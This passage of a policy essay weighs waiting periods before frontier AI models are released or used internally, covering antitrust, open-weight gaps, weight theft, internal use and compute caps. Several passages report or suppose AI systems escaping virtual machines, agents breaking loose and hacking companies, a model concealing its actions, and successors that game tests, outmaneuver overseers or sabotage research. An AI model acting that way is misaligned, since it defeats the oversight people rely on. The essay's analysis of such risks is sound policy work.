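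On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders, by publicly supporting a slowdown, in effect made an illegal agreement to slow AI development, harming their customers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The suit may well fail, because public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal, particularly when the companies kept releasing models. It could still discourage companies from jointly committing to a definite wait, such as 30 days, because that would look much more like an agreement than public statements do.

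In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might make it legally safe to share test results, but it would be less likely to cover a joint promise to keep products off the market, because that directly reduces what customers can buy.

This is a good argument for requiring a waiting period by law. A company that obeys a law has not made a deal with its rivals, and the law would also bind developers who would never have agreed to such a deal.

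### How far behind the open-weight models are

A law could delay releases by every developer that sells a hosted model in America, but it could do little about weights that a foreign company publishes on the internet. The disadvantage of waiting therefore depends partly on how far behind those foreign models are.

On December 3, 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

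The table shows each gap minus a waiting period, assuming that the wait delays only the closed models and that open-weight developers keep their current schedule.

| Open-weight models compared | Gap now | With a 14-day wait | With a 30-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 months | 2.5 months | 2 months | None |
| Best American (Ergo) | 6 months | 5.5 months | 5 months | 3 months |
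| Best in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | 5.5 to 6.5 months | 5 to 6 months | 3 to 4 months |

After a 90-day wait, a closed model would reach the public at about the same time as a free model of similar overall ability, so the closed model's developer would have trouble charging much for it. A 30-day wait would leave the closed model with two-thirds of its lead in overall ability.

The table may exaggerate the loss. Open-weight developers can train their models on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation, but only after the closed model is released. If they depended entirely on distillation, a wait would delay their models by the same number of days and the gap would stay at three months. The actual loss is presumably between that case and what the table shows. Benchmark scores can also make a trailing model look closer than customers would find it in daily use.

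The gap also limits how much good a long wait can do because, as CEPS argues, restraint by closed developers works only until open models catch up. By these figures, a wait meant to protect against risks from general abilities would lose most of its value after about three months, and one meant to protect against hacking after six or seven. A 90-day wait therefore makes more sense for a model whose main danger is hacking than for frontier models in general.

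### Whether a common rule removes the penalty

Supporters of a common rule can cite Anthropic, which dropped its promise to pause because others might not stop, and OpenAI, which wants shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind. If every company must wait 30 days, one with a two-month lead over a rival keeps that lead. The corrected version of Qi's game gives the same result. Companies have an obvious interest in blaming competitors for their own haste, but a binding rule would at least remove that excuse.

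The reply is that the rule would never bind every developer, and in Qi's game a single exempt rival can take the market. How serious this is depends on who is exempt. The US can also make foreign companies wait before selling hosted models there, and Hassabis's plan would apply to frontier models from any country. American companies would still lose sales abroad if the rule delayed their models worldwide. If it delayed them only in the US, they could launch abroad first, and Americans would get the models late, as Europeans did when they waited 71 days for Claude 3 Opus.

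Publishers of open weights in other countries are the exception, and a mandatory wait could hurt their American competitors most. Ergo already trails Kimi by about three months. If a 90-day wait applied to Ergo's successors but not to Kimi's, the gap could double to six months, and more people who want a downloadable model would choose the Chinese one. Exempting American open-weight models would avoid this, but developers can't recall those models after a mistake, as they can with closed ones.

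According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds to worries about China by saying that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain Chinese developers, such as export controls on advanced chips. If the lead is six to 12 months, as Amodei says, a 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of it, and a 30-day delay a twelfth to a sixth.

Even that overstates how much ground a developer would lose to competitors by waiting before public release. Anthropic's later start on pretraining delays the next model itself, whereas a developer waiting to release a finished model can keep working on its successor, and the finished model stays just as capable. The developer does lose revenue, some of which would have paid for more computing power. The fear of losing to China is therefore a much better argument against a long halt to training than against a 30-day wait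 before release.

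## Holding a finished model: theft, leaks and use inside the company

While a developer waits to release a finished model, thieves can try to copy its weights from the company's servers, and staff can use it, including to build its successor. The risk of theft is hard to measure, but the harm a theft could do grows faster than the length of the wait. Several researchers worry more about internal use. They argue that a rule should delay the developer's own use of a new model as well as the public's, or even delay only the developer's.

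### Stolen weights, unauthorized access and leaked information

"Leak" covers three losses that differ greatly in how much a developer can do afterward. Someone who steals the weights can run the model indefinitely, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Someone with unauthorized access to a hosted model can misuse it only until the developer notices and cuts them off. Leaked information, such as a draft announcement, doesn't let anyone run the model, but thieves and rivals learn from it that the model exists and is worth pursuing.

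Anthropic has dealt with both of the milder kinds of incident with Mythos. In March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model, outsiders found a draft announcement in files the company had left open to the public. In April, Anthropic said it was investigating a report that outsiders had used Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. Neither incident is known to have exposed the weights.

Weights have leaked too, though the best-known cases involve models that developers had already shared. Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and somebody posted them on a public forum about a week later. Such cases are weak evidence about theft by governments, because a spy agency that steals a model has good reason to keep the theft secret.

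METR warned in January 2025 that storing a powerful model's weights could pose an unacceptable security threat. In 2024, the research organization RAND had described 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers have since gained better tools. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy simulation, and OpenAI's strongest models found ways out of hardened virtual machines. A laboratory's network is presumably better protected than AISI's simulation, but it also has to withstand people with more money and patience.

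A model might also get out by itself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, who campaign against building superhuman AI, recount how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet and started hacking other companies in July. They say OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July. An agent can get online without copying its weights, and they don't say that these agents copied theirs. But at least one of the models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face was unreleased, so a model can harm outsiders before its release.

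### How the exposure grows

Suppose that each day thieves have the same small chance, h, of stealing the weights of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier. The formula for rare faults then applies, with days in place of conversations. If h were one in 1,000, for illustration, the chance of a theft would be about 3% over 30 days and 9% over 90.

This is a weaker argument against a long wait than it looks, because Heron's weights remain on the servers after release too. The chance of theft over the first year is about 31% whether the public gets the model on the first day or the ninetieth. But the wait can give a thief a head start over defenders. A thief who copies Heron on day 10 of a 90-day wait can use it for 80 days before anyone else outside the company can.

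A longer wait makes theft before release more likely and also gives the thief a longer head start. If the chance of theft is h per day, the average head start for a wait of n days is roughly h × n²/2 days, counting cases without a theft as zero.

| Wait | Chance of theft during the wait | Average head start if a theft happens | Average head start over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4% | About 7 days | 0.1 days |
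| 30 days | 3.0% | About 15 days | 0.4 days |
| 90 days | 8.6% | About 45 days | 3.9 days |

Going from 30 to 90 days triples the wait but multiplies the average head start by almost nine.

The daily risk would vary in practice. It might jump when news of a powerful model gets out, and fall if the developer spends the wait improving its security. Nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of it. If it is one in 100,000, the head start hardly matters even over 90 days. A developer that does nothing with the wait takes on this risk for no benefit.

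Giving defenders access during the wait removes much of the thief's advantage, which is another reason to prefer a staged release like Mythos Preview's to a silent hold. A public release reduces that advantage less than the table suggests, because the thief runs the model without safety classifiers, while most defenders get a version that blocks some of their requests.

### What staff do with the model in the meantime

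A company can start using its own model right away, whereas a theft may never happen. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, called GPT-6 Astra probably the company's "biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available. Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI brought some plans forward by about six months because productivity rose so much. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes this along with OpenAI's figures for its research division. By mid-August, AI agents there were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. These figures measure how much staff used the agents, not how much useful research they produced.

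Safeguards inside a company can be weaker than those on its public products. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Weaker safeguards against misuse are defensible because staff are fewer and better vetted than customers, but that does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own.

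In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues against delaying only public release. He describes a company that first uses a model internally to do much of the research behind a more capable successor, then releases the successor. If the successor turned out to be able and willing to seize power, people would see the disaster after its release, but a test just before release would come too late because the internal model would already have influenced the successor's goals.

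Lifland thinks the company would very likely fail if it tried to keep such a successor locked up. The model could behave well in tests, outmaneuver the people deciding whether to release it, or escape. The company would also badly want to use it because competitors would still be advancing.

In Lifland's account, delay also does harm. If only one company and a few officials know what the newest models can do, nobody else can prepare for them, and those few people gain a great deal of power. Outside researchers cannot study the models or use them for safety work.

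He concedes more on deliberate misuse, where he thinks holding back the first models that could really help with a catastrophic attack probably reduces the danger in the short term. He finds the effect unclear over the next one to five years, because defenders also learn from using models, and he thinks delay is likely to do harm in the longer run. He thinks the biggest drawback of public release is plausibly that it helps rival developers, who can use a released model for their own research or train on its answers. He also accepts that delaying public release could be a political step toward delaying internal use.

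The argument about internal research is persuasive if AI is close to doing that research on its own. Lifland's tentative view that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it is harder to accept. He thought the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe, and he may have been right, but a legislature has to consider smaller harms too. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched only a small share of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, so criminals with the same model could have found many that were still open.

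### How large the gap is

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* estimates the gap for Anthropic from a METR chart. It compares the models that most employees could use with those available to the public, day by day from late February to late September 2026. Employees' models were ahead by an average of about five points on AECI, a capability scale. The average rises to 5.4 if the estimate accounts for the period when Fable 5 was off the market, and falls to 4.5 in another variant.

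The length of that lead in months depends on how quickly models climb the scale. If the best models gained one point a month, a five-point gap would equal five months, and a 30-day wait before public release would add one more point. At two points a month, the same gap would equal two and a half months, but the wait would add two points. A fixed delay that applies only to the public therefore leaves it further behind in capability as progress speeds up.

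Axios reported in late November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. If that view prevails, or if Anthropic's pause on general releases lasts, the gap could widen without any law.

Brinton proposes restricting laboratories to publicly released models for their internal research. He doesn't think this would slow AI development enough on its own, but it would preserve the companies' revenue and let the public see what models they have.

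### A wait before the model helps build its successor

Amodei would delay one kind of internal use because he worries about recursive self-improvement, which he treats as a range of activities. At the harmless end, AI writes code to filter training data. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without people intervening or understanding the work. He says AI can't do that yet but may be able to soon.

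To stop developers before they reach that point, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the proposal in full and calls it promising but wants a longer wait.

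Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period, 14 days instead of the recommended 60 to 90, to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the period, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

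The commitment leaves staff free to use the model for everything else, including safety research. This preserves ordinary work as one of the better ways to find faults, and it was how Anthropic's staff discovered Mythos Preview's rare attempts at concealment. But someone has to enforce the line between permitted and prohibited uses. An engineer who uses the new model to speed up a data pipeline is doing routine programming, yet that work may still help the next model arrive sooner.

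Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits would then add at most 84 days, and less in practice because research would continue during each one.

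### Fingerprints filed with an auditor

Anna Wang proposed a stricter version 19 days before Amodei's essay, in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026). A developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, so it changes if the weights change. For a set number of days afterwards, staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. This period would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults take longer to appear in more capable models, especially those that work in large groups, on long tasks or with a memory.

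The hash would stop a developer from starting the waiting period with a rough checkpoint and then using a better one when the period ended, because the two hashes would not match.

Further training of the same weights would not count as internal use. annawang considered blocking it but feared that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Developers would also keep discovering better training methods during the pause and could apply them all at once when training resumed.

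A model family would come under the rule as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. A minimum capability level would exempt harmless models, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that was already causing damage. A public body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

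Because developers save checkpoints continually, this rule would work more like a permanent lag than a series of pauses. Suppose Heron's developer files a new checkpoint every week under a 10-day wait. Its staff would always have a model to use, but the newest one allowed would be 10 to 17 days old. With a 90-day wait, it would be 90 to 97 days old.

Unlike Amodei's rule, this one would stop staff from doing ordinary work with the newest checkpoint, so they would not come across the faults that such work reveals. Testers would have to imitate that work, with the difficulties that simulated use brings. But the auditor's job would be simpler, because staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing and the auditor would not have to decide whether a particular programming task counted as capability research.

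### Making the model public first

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants to amend Amodei's proposal so that the public can use the model during the wait. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days.

Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without a rule that ties internal research to public release. A release takes a lot of work that doesn't help internal research, such as building classifiers, preparing cloud services, dealing with lawyers and training the model to design slides. Powerful releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs. A company that expects enormous profits from reaching superintelligence first also has less reason to care about revenue from its current model. The rule would give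 it a reason to keep releasing.

He responds to the charge that some models are too dangerous for the public by arguing that those models are also too dangerous to use to build their successors. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, he says, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents planting hidden flaws in the next model.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A model can be loyal to its makers and still be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist, and a company can vet 5,000 employees in a way it can't vet 500 million users. A monitor designed to detect weapons questions also differs from one designed to detect sabotage. But Patel is right that a company should not treat "unsafe for the public" as permission to use a model freely for its most consequential work.

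The amendment would let developers take time to build safeguards before release. Public versions could refuse to do advanced AI research, which would limit how much they help rivals. Developers could also release a restricted version. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for internal research as long as Fable had been public for the required time.

However, it would also give developers a reason to rush safety testing, because each day of testing before release would postpone the day when the model could help with research. A minimum wait before public release would counter that incentive but lengthen the total delay. The table shows how the proposals would apply to Heron, which finishes training on April 5 and will be released publicly on April 15 if no rule delays it.

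| Rule | What the developer may not do at first | Heron may help build its successor from |
|---|---|---|
| A wait before public release only | Release Heron to the public | As soon as staff can use it |
| Anthropic's trial, 14 days | Use it for capability research | April 19 |
| Amodei's proposal, 60 to 90 days | Use it for capability research | June 4 to July 4 |
| Wang's proposal, 10 to 90 days | Use it for anything except safety testing | April 15 to July 4 |
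| Patel's amendment, 90 days in public | Use it for capability research | July 14 |
| Patel's amendment after a 30-day wait for the public, starting April 12 | Both | August 10 |

The dates for Wang's proposal assume that the developer files the final checkpoint's hash on April 5. An earlier checkpoint could become available sooner.

### Simulations of the wait

Two groups have estimated how much AI development would slow if companies had to wait before using a new model for internal research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect on two earlier milestones: the full automation of AI research, when AI matches the best human researchers, and the point when AI can do nearly all white-collar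 work.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The two figures, two months and 126 days, differ less than they seem to because they measure delays to different events. Each new model has to wait, so the total delay is longer for a later milestone, which more models come before. The wait also matters more once AI does most of the research, because the difference between the newest model and the previous one then has a bigger effect on the pace of research.

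The two sets of figures agree, but this is weak confirmation because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI development might accelerate. If that model is wrong, both sets are wrong.

A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days per model because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. If a new model would let them work 20% faster, the work they do during the wait would have taken 50 days with it, so they lose 10 days. If it would double their speed, they lose 30 days. These losses add up over many improvements, so the total can exceed the length of a single wait.

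Lifland describes his group's assumptions as generous. They assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, under which a developer could make a long series of small improvements and argue that none was significant. The estimates are medians of wide distributions, so the actual delay could be much shorter or longer.

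The effect of a wait also depends on how fast AI research would progress without one. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected AI research to be fully automated in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They relied partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If AI contributes less than that, keeping the newest model out of research for 60 days would have less effect.

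The group estimates that Anthropic's separate decision to start pretraining its next model six weeks late would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because researchers continue to improve their methods while the training run waits. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A 14-day wait before each new model is used in the research would delay those capabilities longer, if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

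Whether any of these delays is long enough depends on what people hope to do with the time. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock object that his proposals would not gain that much time. In their results, as the waiting period grows from 14 to 60 days, each extra day of waiting adds about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate continued, each model would have to wait about six months to gain one extra year, though this extrapolates far from only two results.

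Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little. He believes that learning how to make superintelligent AI safe will take many more years of work, and that America's lead over China is much shorter. He therefore wants AI research to pause while the United States seeks an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Their disagreement over 60 or 90 days comes mostly from a larger one about how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe.

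In August, before Amodei's essays, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had suggested a much longer lag in *How to pace the US frontier*. Under one of their options, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. One of their reasons, which had little to do with speed, was that the lag would give people nine months to find out whether they could trust a model before it had the chance to sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.

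### Limits on computing power

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a different way to slow research, which is to cap capability research at 15% of a company's computing power. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. That is nearly three times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, although the two estimates may concern delays to different events.

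The company would use the remaining computing power for customers, safeguards and safety research. In their illustration, the share of computing power used for capability research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers would therefore get more from existing models, whereas a wait before public release keeps a new model from them.

The longer version by Dean and Larsen (2026) describes how an auditor could check compliance. The company would log every computing job, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says were not capability research.

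The weak point is deciding which work counts as capability research. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety, but they admit that they can't define the boundary precisely. A company could also mislabel research or run it on somebody else's computers. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could limit the error to about six percentage points even if companies were trying hard to cheat. That is still large against a 15% cap, since the true share could be about 21%.

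In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and a co-author (elifland and romeo, 2026) judge a cap on R&D compute to be about as good as a deployment lag, or slightly better. Politics aside, they would prefer both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more lasting benefits. They think the two are close enough that if one is much more feasible, supporters should push for that one.

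A cap by itself would let a company use its newest and least understood model for all the research it was still allowed to do. A lag would keep that model out of research but let the company use as much computing power as it liked with older models. The cap looks better to someone who mainly fears that research will move too fast, and the lag looks better to someone who fears that a model will corrupt its successor.

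The records that Dean and Larsen want could also help enforce a waiting period. Each record of internal use would identify the model and any research jobs it had started. An auditor with those records and a list of filed hashes could check whether a developer had used a checkpoint before its waiting period ended.
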